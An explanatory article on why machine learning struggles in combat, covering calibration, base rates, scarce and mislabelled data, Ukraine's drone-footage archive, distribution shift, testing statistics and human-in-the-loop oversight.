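# Limits of machine learning in combat: scarce data, ambiguous evidence, and decisions such as nuclear launch

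## How machine learning enters a military decision

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it to find vehicles in aerial images, merge reports from many sensors, draft plans and steer some drones at the end of their flight. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists two conditions for such uses, enough data and a suitably bounded task. Combat often meets neither condition. Examples are few or old, the same evidence can fit either a fighter or a farmer, and some decisions, above all whether to launch nuclear weapons, depend as much on a government's values as on the facts.

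### From labelled images to a decision

Suppose an air force wants to find mobile missile launchers in drone photographs. It starts with training data, the examples from which the system will derive its rule, in this case several thousand aerial images. An analyst gives each image a label, "launcher" or "no launcher", which serves as the correct answer. The "no launcher" images need to be chosen as carefully as the others. If they show only empty desert, the system can do well by learning to tell vehicles from sand, so they should also include fuel tankers, cranes and buses. Some labels may be wrong, since the analyst often works from the same blurred picture and can seldom inspect the vehicle in person. Others go out of date, a problem at issue in the strike on a school at Minab in Iran.

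To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each point. The classifier is a long formula that turns this grid into a single output between 0 and 1. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A training program adjusts them using labelled images, without anyone having to write down what a launcher looks like. It runs an image through the formula, measures how far the output is from the label, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next image. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For a real launcher, an output of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, while an output of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce large errors. Engineers then test the classifier on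 labelled images that they kept out of the training.

A new photograph comes in, and the classifier gives it a confidence score of 0.83. This means an 83 per cent chance of a launcher only if the classifier is well calibrated, that is, if its confidence scores match how often it is right. About 83 per cent of all the images that score near 0.83 should then show a launcher. Engineers can check this on test images, but a classifier can lose its calibration under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

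Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. A low threshold misses few launchers and produces many false positives, cases wrongly flagged as the thing looked for. A high one does the reverse. More data will not say where to put it, because the answer depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let B be the value of destroying a real launcher and C the harm of striking anything else, on one common scale, and let p be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. If the only choice is between striking and doing nothing, a strike is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is more than zero when

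p > C / (B + C).

A commander who thinks a wrong strike nine times as bad as a correct strike is good needs a p above 0.9. One who gives the two equal weight would strike at anything above 0.5. With the same photograph and a well-calibrated 0.83, the first holds fire and the second does not. (The sum is a simplification: the law of armed conflict sets requirements that do not reduce to one scale of costs, and in practice the commander can often send another drone to look again.)

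### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A classifier with good test results can still be wrong most of the times it raises a flag. This happens when the thing it looks for is rare. The base rate is how common launchers are before anyone considers the evidence in a particular image, and Bayes' rule gives the way to combine it with that evidence. In words: the probability that a flagged image shows a launcher is the share of all images that show one and get a flag, divided by the share of all images that get a flag, rightly or wrongly. With L for "launcher" and F for "flag", and a vertical bar for "given":

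P(L | F) = P(F | L) × P(L) / [P(F | L) × P(L) + P(F | not L) × P(not L)]

Here P(L) is the base rate, P(F | L) is the share of launchers the system flags, and P(F | not L) is the share of other images it flags by mistake.

In a hypothetical search, a classifier catches 90 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everything else. Drones search a wide region and return 100,000 images, of which 100 show a launcher. The classifier flags 90 of those and 999 of the other 99,900, so about 8 per cent of its 1,089 flags are correct. If the drones instead search a known missile base, where one image in ten shows a launcher, about 91 per cent of the same classifier's flags are correct. Automation saves the most labour in wide searches for rare objects, but those are also the searches in which a flag without other evidence is least likely to be correct.

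The base rate also affects the confidence score. Engineers often train on a set with about as many launchers as non-launchers, since a classifier learns little from a handful of positive cases. Scores from a classifier trained this way reflect a base rate of one half. If the score of 0.83 was well calibrated on that set, and the real base rate is one in a thousand, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to roughly half of one per cent. This correction is easy when engineers know the true base rate, but in war they mostly have to guess it because the enemy is hiding the launchers.

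### Language models, decision support and autonomous weapons

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and can plan or recommend actions. Unlike an image classifier, it doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels. It learns through the same cycle of guess and correction, but it guesses the next word or piece of a word, and the correct answer is whatever comes next in the text. Developers usually train it further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings. The finished model writes by predicting one piece of text after another, which is why Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, counts text generators as statistical prediction, along with weather forecasts and image recognition.

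In practice, an officer will find it harder to check a language model's advice than a classifier's output. Testers can run a launcher classifier on a thousand labelled photographs and count its mistakes. But a request for a language model to compare three convoy routes may be new, and there may be no agreed right answer to compare the reply with. A language model's statement that it is "highly confident" is also not a calibrated score, because the probabilities inside the model apply to pieces of text rather than to whether its advice is correct. Many current models also accept images, so one product may both examine the photograph and write the recommendation.

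The same kind of model can be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends, and formally leaves the decision to a person. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees; developers now train them on data instead. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) classifies mines as autonomous weapons, so the category includes weapons with no machine learning. The launcher classifier could serve in either role. A score above its threshold draws a box around a vehicle on an analyst's screen, but the same score and threshold could start the dive of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until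 it finds something to attack.

Military writers describe the person's place by reference to a "loop", the cycle from observation to action:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person supervises the individual action.

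These terms settle who can approve or stop an attack, but not how much that person knows when doing so. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an outlet for defence commentary, describes a system that filters out the alternatives and presents one "best" target. The commander is in the loop by any definition but has only one option to approve. The article proposes doctrine that requires systems to show rival hypotheses and uncertainty, even if this slows the process somewhat. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a more hopeful division of labour, at least in principle, in which software takes over technical detail and could leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law.

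### What AI does in combat in 2026

In 2026, militaries use machine learning mainly to analyse intelligence, plan operations and guide drones. War on the Rocks reports that systems search imagery and propose targets faster than people can independently verify them. Other systems combine data from many sources. Wood and colleagues describe one, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, which takes in satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data along with social media posts, and which users can query in plain English. They caution that much of what journalists write about Palantir echoes the company's marketing. In planning, decision-support systems generate and rank courses of action, and vendors advertise language models for briefings and reports. Drone makers use image recognition for the last stretch of an attack, so that a drone can continue to its target after it loses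 contact with its operator. This is useful when the enemy jams the connection, but the operator can then no longer call off the attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) uses this tension to argue for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Because so much is secret, it is hard to establish from outside how far these systems have displaced people. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) holds that human judgement stayed central to targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, although AI changed how that judgement worked.

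### Prediction and judgement

The classifier supplied the probability in the threshold calculation above, but not the values B and C. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay based a general account of military AI on this division. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, whether about the future or about what a photograph shows now, and "judgement" to mean deciding what outcomes are worth and what to do. In the standard example, from *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), a forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much one minds getting wet and how much one dislikes carrying it.

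In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning has made prediction easier, and that this makes good data and human judgment more valuable. An air force that can scan a hundred times as many photographs needs better data to scan them with, and it has to decide far more often what to do when the software flags something. Commercial firms often have both good data and clear aims. An online shop, for example, records millions of purchases and aims to increase them. Armed forces at war may have neither. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that greater reliance on AI makes people more important to military power, contrary to the common picture of machines replacing soldiers.

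Much depends on whether people can exercise judgement in advance. If a commander can state precisely which action follows from which finding, a machine can apply that judgement to thousands of cases, which favours control from the top. Lindsay says this requires a rule of the form "if X then Y" and enough data to tell X from not X, as in video games. When the right action depends on local detail, each prediction needs a fresh decision, and the work moves down to junior personnel. *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier essay by Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), compares this with medicine, where some diagnoses dictate the treatment, but treatment for diabetes or depression depends largely on the patient.

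The 2020 essay sorts military tasks by these two factors.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work as a team. Example: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage. Example: strategy and command |

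Tasks with clear goals but scarce data are the ones most easily mistaken for good uses of machine learning. An order to destroy every launcher is clear, but that does not improve a classifier trained on too few launchers. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops after a false positive. The opposite problem arises in intelligence work, where reports are abundant but people must keep asking whether they are still relevant to the mission. A task's data and goal can also change during a war, because an enemy who learns what the machine predicts well has a strong reason to change the problem or corrupt the data.

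On Lindsay's theory, the disorder of combat should make automated systems fail, yet armies already field loitering munitions and armed drones with automated functions. Lindsay replies that war always has some structure. Doctrine, geography and standard procedures make some combat tasks regular enough to automate, and he expects automation to go furthest where military work most resembles civilian bureaucracy. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any system that succeeds can be taken afterwards as proof that its task was regular.

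Language models make it harder to reserve judgement for people. The claim that machines cannot supply judgement is partly true by definition, if judgement means stating what people want. But software that ranks plans of attack must weigh speed, ammunition and civilian lives against one another, and if no officer set those weights, they came from the training or from the wording of the request. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that using language-model agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for data fusion leaves human judgement without effect in that part of the process. It also considers the answer that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they developed and tested the system. It responds that if those people's intentions cannot explain a particular outcome, their judgement does not serve the purpose for which human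 judgement was demanded.

This argument is philosophical rather than empirical, and it contradicts Goldfarb and Lindsay less directly than it may seem to, because judgement can become more valuable even as officers exercise less of it. The two sides disagree about whether armed forces will respond to the greater need for judgement. A failure to respond would matter a great deal on some questions, such as what is worth killing and dying for, which *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) ranks as the highest matter of judgement.

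## Why war supplies too little training data

Armed forces record more video than their analysts can watch, but they still lack training data. An air force that wants to find missile launchers needs labelled pictures of launchers, taken in conditions like those of the next search. Another thousand hours of empty road add little. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat sparse data as one of two reasons to leave a military task to people.

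*AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers software that advises commanders and divides the software's data problems into poor quality, skew and scarcity. Two reports from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) cover autonomous systems. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that these systems must collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop them, and that combat makes this difficult. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common faults as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data and a mismatch between development and use.

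### Rare events and unlike wars

Some of the events commanders most want to predict have happened only a few times. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the CSET researchers, estimates that a system could learn from hundreds of uprisings at most, compared with orders of magnitude more weather events. Weather forecasters can also check today's forecast tomorrow, while years may pass between chances to test a model that predicts uprisings. Early-warning systems for nuclear attack have no real attack to learn from.

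Large amounts of background material can hide this shortage. Probasco and colleagues cite GLIMPS, which the American contractor Leidos advertises as forecasting instability up to five years ahead from millions of pieces of open-source intelligence. But a model trained on ten million posts written before 200 uprisings still has only 200 outcomes for testing which clues matter. If 10,000 irrelevant clues each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting the past record well, about ten will fit it by luck and appear to predict uprisings.

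Examples of enemy equipment can be as scarce as examples of uprisings, because an enemy hides its most valuable weapons and may own only a few. CSET advises that in such cases traditional intelligence analysis can be more useful than a trained system, since it draws on a richer understanding of the context. An analyst who has never seen a picture of a new launcher can still work out that it needs a road strong enough to carry it and fuel trucks nearby.

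Pooling examples from several wars helps only as far as the wars are alike. Pictures of pickup trucks in a desert insurgency are of little use for teaching a model to recognise armoured columns in a northern forest. Breaking Defense (2020), a defence news site, quoted one specialist who asked whether developers should deliberately favour odd examples in training, because a new war was "almost certain" to bring things that nobody had seen before. That would help with oddities already in the data, but it would also shift the base rate that the scores reflect, and it can't supply examples of things that first appear in the next war. *AI Would Have Failed to Protect Mosul*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, observes that AI programs improve the longer they work on a set of problems. If so, they will tend to be weakest in the first weeks of an unfamiliar war, when commanders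 may need help most.

### Missing records and missing labels

Armed forces also keep much of their combat data secret, so the engineers who build a system may never see the most useful examples. Other records are stored in systems that do not exchange information, as with the databases behind the Minab strike. Even after the systems are connected, one unit may log "tracked vehicle" where another logs "tank", and somebody has to decide whether the two labels mean the same thing before a training program can use both. In *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation from Finland, Vasankari (2026) concludes that military AI depends on compatible infrastructure, ways for operators to annotate data and send back corrections, and people who understand both the data and the doctrine.

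Sensors record a biased sample of what happens. A drone that flies over one highway every day produces thousands of images of that highway, and a classifier trained on them may do badly in the villages on either side. CSET calls this skewed data and notes that it affects information about a commander's own side as well as the enemy. Units with poor radio links may fail to report where they are, while one busy sensor sends so much data that both people and software give it too much weight. Some enemies are also better than others at hiding or feeding false information to observers. The Mosul essay describes how exaggerations in the defenders' own reports contributed to the city's fall to Islamic State, and no algorithm could have corrected those reports.

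Combat footage is also hard to label accurately. After an air force strikes a vehicle in enemy territory, usually nobody goes to see who was inside. If the strike team thought the passengers were fighters, the analyst who later labels the same footage for training will probably think so too.

Labelling errors distort testing as much as training. Suppose analysts get one label in ten wrong. A classifier that judged every case correctly would score only 90 per cent against their labels, while one that repeated all their mistakes would score 100 per cent. Engineers who chose the classifier with the higher score would choose the worse one. Collecting ten times as many clips labelled the same way would only make them more confident in that choice.

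The data also has a gap because a force seldom learns whether the people it watched but decided not to strike were fighters, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. The people spared are often the doubtful cases, for which a commander would most like help.

Holland Michel says data problems of this sort lead to "known unknowns", in which an armed force can be certain that an autonomous system will fail at some point but not know how. In UNIDIR (2021), the press release for his study, he describes the ways such systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is a little strong, because engineers who know that their training data contain no snow can foresee trouble in winter, even if they can't say which vehicle the system will get wrong. The word better fits failures caused by gaps that nobody has noticed, and missing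 records and unchecked labels produce many of those gaps.

### What a small sample costs

Suppose that engineers obtain 20 real pictures of an enemy launcher, use all of them as a test, and find that their classifier recognises 18. The observed rate is 90 per cent, but the rate over a very long run of similar pictures could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard way to put a range around such a figure is the Wilson method. With p̂ for the observed rate and n for the number of pictures, the ends of the range are

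(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, that is, a range calculated so that about 95 in 100 such tests would capture the true rate. For 18 out of 20 it runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. A commander who reads "90 per cent" on a slide may therefore have a system that misses three launchers in ten, or one that misses about one in thirty. With 1,800 out of 2,000 the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 89 to 91 per cent. It takes a hundred times as many pictures to make the range roughly a tenth as wide.

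Forecasts have the same uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues recommend that software report that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with certain warning signs, rather than announce a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. This is better, and adding the number of cases would improve it further. If the 90 per cent stands for 18 cases out of 20, the interval is again 70 to 97 per cent, and that does not account for any differences between the next country and the earlier ones.

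Measuring rare errors takes even larger samples. If a classifier wrongly flags a share q of harmless vehicles, the chance that it gets through n of them without an error is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n of roughly 3/q. So if a classifier raises no false alarms on 300 harmless vehicles, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 vehicles without a false alarm. In the wide search for launchers described earlier, cutting the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to one in a thousand would raise the share of correct flags from about 8 to about 47 per cent. The test would need pictures of vehicles such as tankers and cranes, not empty sand, and 3,000 of those are hard to collect.

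These calculations also hold only if each picture is a separate piece of evidence, and frames from the same video are not. Suppose the 2,000 pictures were 100 frames each of 20 vehicles. Frames of one vehicle share its paint, surroundings and light, so the classifier tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. The equivalent number of independent pictures is estimated as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of pictures, m is the number of frames per vehicle, and r is the correlation between results for the same vehicle, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the 2,000 frames are equivalent to about 40 independent pictures, and the interval around 90 per cent widens again, to about 77 to 96 per cent.

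### Synthetic images, simulation and pretraining

When engineers have few examples, the most direct solution is to make more. A graphics program can use a 3D model of a launcher to produce 50,000 pictures of it from every angle, in fog, at dusk or half under a net. Every label is correct because the program placed the launcher in the scene. This helps when the engineers know what the launcher looks like and lack only variety, but it fails when the model is a guess. If they built it from three blurred photographs, the pictures add only the engineers' assumptions to what those photographs show, and a wrong guess about the shape of the cab will appear in every picture. A classifier trained on the generated pictures may also learn traces of the graphics software that no real photograph has.

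Simulation applies the same idea to behaviour. *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes the usual steps. Engineers build a digital model of the vehicle, run it in simulated surroundings made as realistic as possible, train the system on the results, and then transfer what it has learned to a real vehicle to see whether it still works. For military platforms this can take months or years. Often the training does not fully carry over, a problem known as the simulation-to-real gap. DARPA's example is a drone that goes from a dense city to a coast, where the surroundings look very different. Driverless cars and warehouse robots have the same problem, but their owners can restrict them to a mapped area, which an army can seldom do.

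The gap between simulation and reality depends mostly on how well people understand what they are simulating. Probasco and colleagues distinguish physics from human choice. Engineers can simulate a missile's flight, fire a real one and correct the simulation, but they can't check a simulated village this way. If a designer assumes that villagers run from checkpoints, they will do so in a million simulated days, and the system will learn to rely on that behaviour. Probasco and colleagues also cite research which found that few tactical or operational models based on anything other than physics have ever been adequately checked against reality. Armies still use such models to organise their thinking and challenge assumptions, which seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the output as a record of events.

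In pretraining, engineers first train a classifier on millions of ordinary civilian photographs, from which it develops weights that respond to edges, textures and common shapes. They then adjust it with the few military pictures they have, often changing only the last part of the formula, which turns those features into an answer. Because this step changes far fewer weights, it needs far fewer examples. Pretraining is probably the most useful of the three methods for recognising visible objects, but it works less well the more the military images differ from the civilian ones. Heat images taken from directly overhead, for example, have little in common with ordinary photographs.

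Language models take pretraining furthest, and a current one may have learned from thousands of books about war. But many of those books describe the same few wars, so the model still has few outcomes to learn from on a question such as when a besieged government surrenders, however many historians have written about each one.

These methods do little to reduce the number of real images needed for testing. A pretrained classifier may need only 20 pictures of launchers for training, but a reliable estimate of its error rate still takes hundreds of other real pictures. Testers could use synthetic images too. Voogd studied this approach for military object detectors and lists its advantages as low cost and not needing restricted operational data. But Voogd also warns that testers must first establish whether the simulation is a suitable substitute, partly by comparing performance on real images,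 so they still need some real images, though perhaps fewer.

### Ukraine's archive of drone footage

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that combat data need not be scarce. By early 2026, Ukraine had collected millions of hours of aerial video and systematic combat statistics, which few other countries have, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. The government has since opened parts of this archive to developers in stages. In January, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported on the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and check their algorithms. More than 100 companies had access by 11 June, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026).

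Ukraine then opened its data to foreign partners. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* reported that on 12 March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies the use of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. In September, Ukraine agreed to let up to 12 British arms companies train models on five million frames, a figure from Mukhina (2026), *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. The companies use a platform called Avengers AI Labs, and the data stay inside it. Separately, the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models for drone swarms on half a million hours of footage from the war, according to Hale (2026), *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

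At 25 frames a second, five million frames is about 56 hours of video, so if the archive holds millions of hours, people have probably labelled only a tiny part of it. Frames from the same flight also resemble one another. But even if each flight counts as only one example, tens of thousands of flights are a very large sample by military standards. The test above, with its 20 launcher pictures, does not represent a project of this size.

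The footage also shows behavior that no peacetime exercise would produce. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, from an outlet the Ukrainian government launched, mentions soldiers who jump aside and drivers who swerve as a drone closes in. A system that must track a target through its last few seconds can learn from thousands of real escapes. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Ukraine intends to use the data to train models for semi-autonomous weapons.

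It is harder for outsiders to establish how well the resulting models work. Fedorov's announcement, as The Straits Times reported it, gave the size of the archive but no accuracy figures for anything trained on it. A buyer would want to know, for instance, how often a drone still hits the right vehicle after jamming cuts the link to its pilot, and how often it turns towards a wrong one. The Ukrainian government also has reasons to praise its own data. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, describe the offer as a way to turn battlefield data into strategic leverage. The eagerness of foreign companies suggests that people who build such systems expect the archive to help, but most of the public evidence concerns the training data rather than the models' performance.

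The tasks most like those in the archive are the ones drone pilots in Ukraine carry out every day, such as spotting an armoured vehicle from a small drone and keeping it in view during the attack. Examples are plentiful, and their labels are fairly reliable because a tank is recognisable and the video often shows whether the drone hit it. In terms of Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, the war in Ukraine has moved this task from sparse to plentiful data. Their theory allows for this, but general statements about scarce data in war now need an exception for such tasks.

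The same kind of video is less useful for training a classifier to tell fighters from civilians. Much of the archive records attacks, so it mainly shows what pilots had already decided to strike, in areas near the front that many civilians had fled. It probably contains far fewer examples of farmers, medics and people on their way to work, which a classifier would need to learn to recognize people who aren't fighters. A pilot's decision to attack a man on foot also reflects only what the pilot believed about him, and more footage of the same kind would not show whether that belief was correct.

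The archive of drone footage helps least with the larger decisions of a campaign. A model that predicts whether an offensive will succeed has to learn from past offensives, and four years of war between the same two armies have produced few of them, even if many drones filmed each one. There are also few examples from which a model could learn to predict what the Russian government will do next.

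## When the battlefield differs from the data, and what testing can show

A classifier trained on Ukraine's archive has learned from many images of tanks in Ukrainian fields, but an army that buys it may need to use it over a desert, with a different camera, against vehicles that Russia doesn't own. This mismatch between training data and conditions of use is called distribution shift, and it can make a system unreliable whether it was trained on 20 images or millions. Engineers can measure accuracy only under conditions they can reproduce, so tests can't show how closely the next battle will resemble those conditions.

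### How a classifier can be wrong and confident

Suppose a launcher classifier relies on a single feature, r, the length of a vehicle's outline divided by its width. A drone took all the training pictures from a low angle, and in them launchers have an r of about 3 and other vehicles an r of about 2. From these pictures the training program arrives at the formula

z = 4r − 10

and the classifier turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

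score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A typical launcher has a z of 2 and scores 0.88, while a typical vehicle of any other kind has a z of −2 and scores 0.12. The score is exactly one half at an r of 2.5, so that is the boundary between the two answers.

The air force then switches to a camera that looks straight down, which changes the vehicles' outlines. A long fuel tanker now has an r of 5, so its z is 10 and its score is 0.99995. That is well above a typical launcher's score, although no training picture contained an outline like the tanker's. The formula doesn't measure how familiar a picture is, because the score depends only on how far r is above or below 2.5. That distance was a good guide in the training pictures, where vehicles far above the boundary were nearly always launchers. It is a worse guide with the new camera, so accuracy falls, but a large r still produces a high score.

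Real classifiers combine thousands of features that nobody picked by hand, and they can fail in the same way. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares training to fitting a curve through scattered points. The curve stays close to the truth where the points are close together, but the data don't constrain it in a wide gap. There, a flexible model such as a deep neural network can be far from the truth, yet it still returns an answer for every point.

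The correct label for an image can change even when the image looks the same. If an enemy captures tanks and uses them, a classifier trained to label that type of tank "friendly" will keep doing so. A check for unusual inputs would not detect the error, because the images resemble the training data.

### The Air Force test and the DARPA exercise

Two American cases show the problem. Both became public through officials' spoken accounts, which leave out much that a test report would include.

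In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile with a sensor that viewed it at an angle. Engineers then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the resulting accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent" and said the program was confident it was right 90 percent of the time. The original report is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) also carried the story in a news digest, but it credited Defense One and so is not a second source.

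The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and a new sensor and angle can alter nearly every number in an image, so Defense One's phrase "subtle tweak" understates the change. Because several things changed together, the account can't show which one caused the poor performance. It also omits the number of images. The 90 per cent might be the program's average confidence score or the share of its answers that came with high confidence, but either way it wasn't a measured success rate.

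Simpson found the overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and the earlier threshold calculation shows why. If a commander gives a correct strike and a wrong one equal weight, at one unit each, a strike with a 0.9 probability of being correct has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1, a gain of 0.8. If the true probability is 0.25, the expected value is 0.25 − 0.75, a loss of 0.5. Had the program been just as inaccurate but reported 25 per cent confidence, the commander would have had reason to hold fire.

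Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm and thought the Air Force should continue with such programs. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator also cited by Defense One, attributes this brittleness to data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others.

The other case comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme to help infantry squads sense people approaching. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described it to the writer Paul Scharre, who included it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from the book, and Business Insider reports that extracts had circulated on Twitter before publication, so all these versions rest on Root's recollection.

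Marines spent six days walking in front of the system so that engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot that carried it and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him. The training data showed people walking, and the system could recognise little else. According to Root, the pair under the box could be heard giggling, so a human sentry would have had little trouble detecting them.

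The Marines caused this distribution shift on purpose. A test with a thousand ordinary pedestrians might have given an excellent detection rate that was accurate for ordinary pedestrians. But an enemy looks for the cases in which a system fails and produces more of them, so a failure that affects one person in a thousand during testing may affect most of the people the system needs to detect in battle. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the exercise did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. Current image models learn from far larger datasets and would probably do better against a cardboard box, but opponents would keep looking for other ways to fool them.

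### Calibration, unfamiliar inputs and guarantees

Engineers can often correct overconfidence with little effort if they have labelled images from the conditions of use. In a standard method called temperature scaling, they divide z by a constant, T, which they choose so that the confidence scores match the classifier's accuracy on images kept out of training. If z is 4.6, for example, the classifier reports a confidence of 0.99. With a T of 2, z becomes 2.3 and the confidence drops to 0.91.

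The Air Force case shows the limits of this correction. In a classifier with two possible answers, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a z of about 2.2. Dividing that by any positive T leaves it above zero, so the score can shrink towards 0.5 but never reach 0.25, and the classifier's answer stays the same. Engineers would also have needed labelled pictures from the new sensor to choose T, and with enough of those they could have retrained the classifier instead.

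A more ambitious approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. A system can compare the features of a new image with those of the training images and raise a warning when the distance is large. It can also use an ensemble, which is a group of classifiers trained from different random starting points, and check whether they agree. They usually agree on familiar images but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. But they all learned from the same data, so they can make the same mistake. If every training image had a low camera angle, all the classifiers may treat a long outline as a sign of a launcher.

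These warnings need thresholds too. If engineers set one so that 5 per cent of ordinary images trigger it, a drone that returns 100,000 ordinary images will send analysts 5,000 false alarms. Engineers can test the warning system only on the kinds of unusual images they have thought of, and they might think of snow and smoke but not somersaults.

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. One is conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible labels, such as "launcher or crane", instead of a single one. The set contains the correct label in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90 per cent. Engineers take a fresh batch of labelled images, look at the score the classifier gave each correct label, and find the cutoff that about 90 per cent of those scores reach. For a new image, the system lists every label whose score reaches the cutoff. The guarantee holds even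 if the classifier is poor, but the lists will then be long and of little use.

The guarantee assumes that the new image and the labelled batch are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. A change of sensor breaks this assumption, but the system will keep printing its lists with no sign that the 90 per cent no longer holds. Some newer versions give more weight to the labelled images that most resemble the new conditions, which requires a good estimate of how conditions have changed. Others adjust the cutoff as errors are found, which requires prompt correct answers that a force seldom gets after a strike in enemy territory.

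Stadelmann and colleagues list ensembles, calibrated scores and methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs among the ways to manage uncertainty. They add that these often need extra computing power and specialist skill, that many existing systems lack them, and that a model with them can still give wrong answers with high confidence. A less technical safeguard is to keep the task narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that operators who use AI for restricted purposes still have a fairly good sense of what the answer should look like and can check it. This seems right for a routine supply estimate, but the safeguard helps less in a search for objects that no operator has seen.

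### The rule of three

How many successful trials would it take to trust an autonomous weapon? The earlier calculation about 300 harmless vehicles used a shortcut known as the rule of three, which also gives an answer here. Let q now be the chance of a wrongful attack in any one trial, and n the number of independent trials, all without a failure. The 95 per cent upper bound on q comes from the same equation as before:

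(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

To show that a weapon makes fewer than one wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

Even a very good weapon can fail this test. If its true rate is one wrongful attack in 100,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, it still has about a one in four chance of making at least one wrongful attack in 30,000 trials. At 100 trials a day, the test would take 300 days, and a developer who retrained the classifier halfway through would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

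The trials must also be representative of combat. Suppose that 1 per cent of encounters in war are of a kind the testers left out, and that the weapon attacks wrongly in half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, or 50 in 10,000, however many trials it passed. A simulator can run 30,000 trials overnight, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world.

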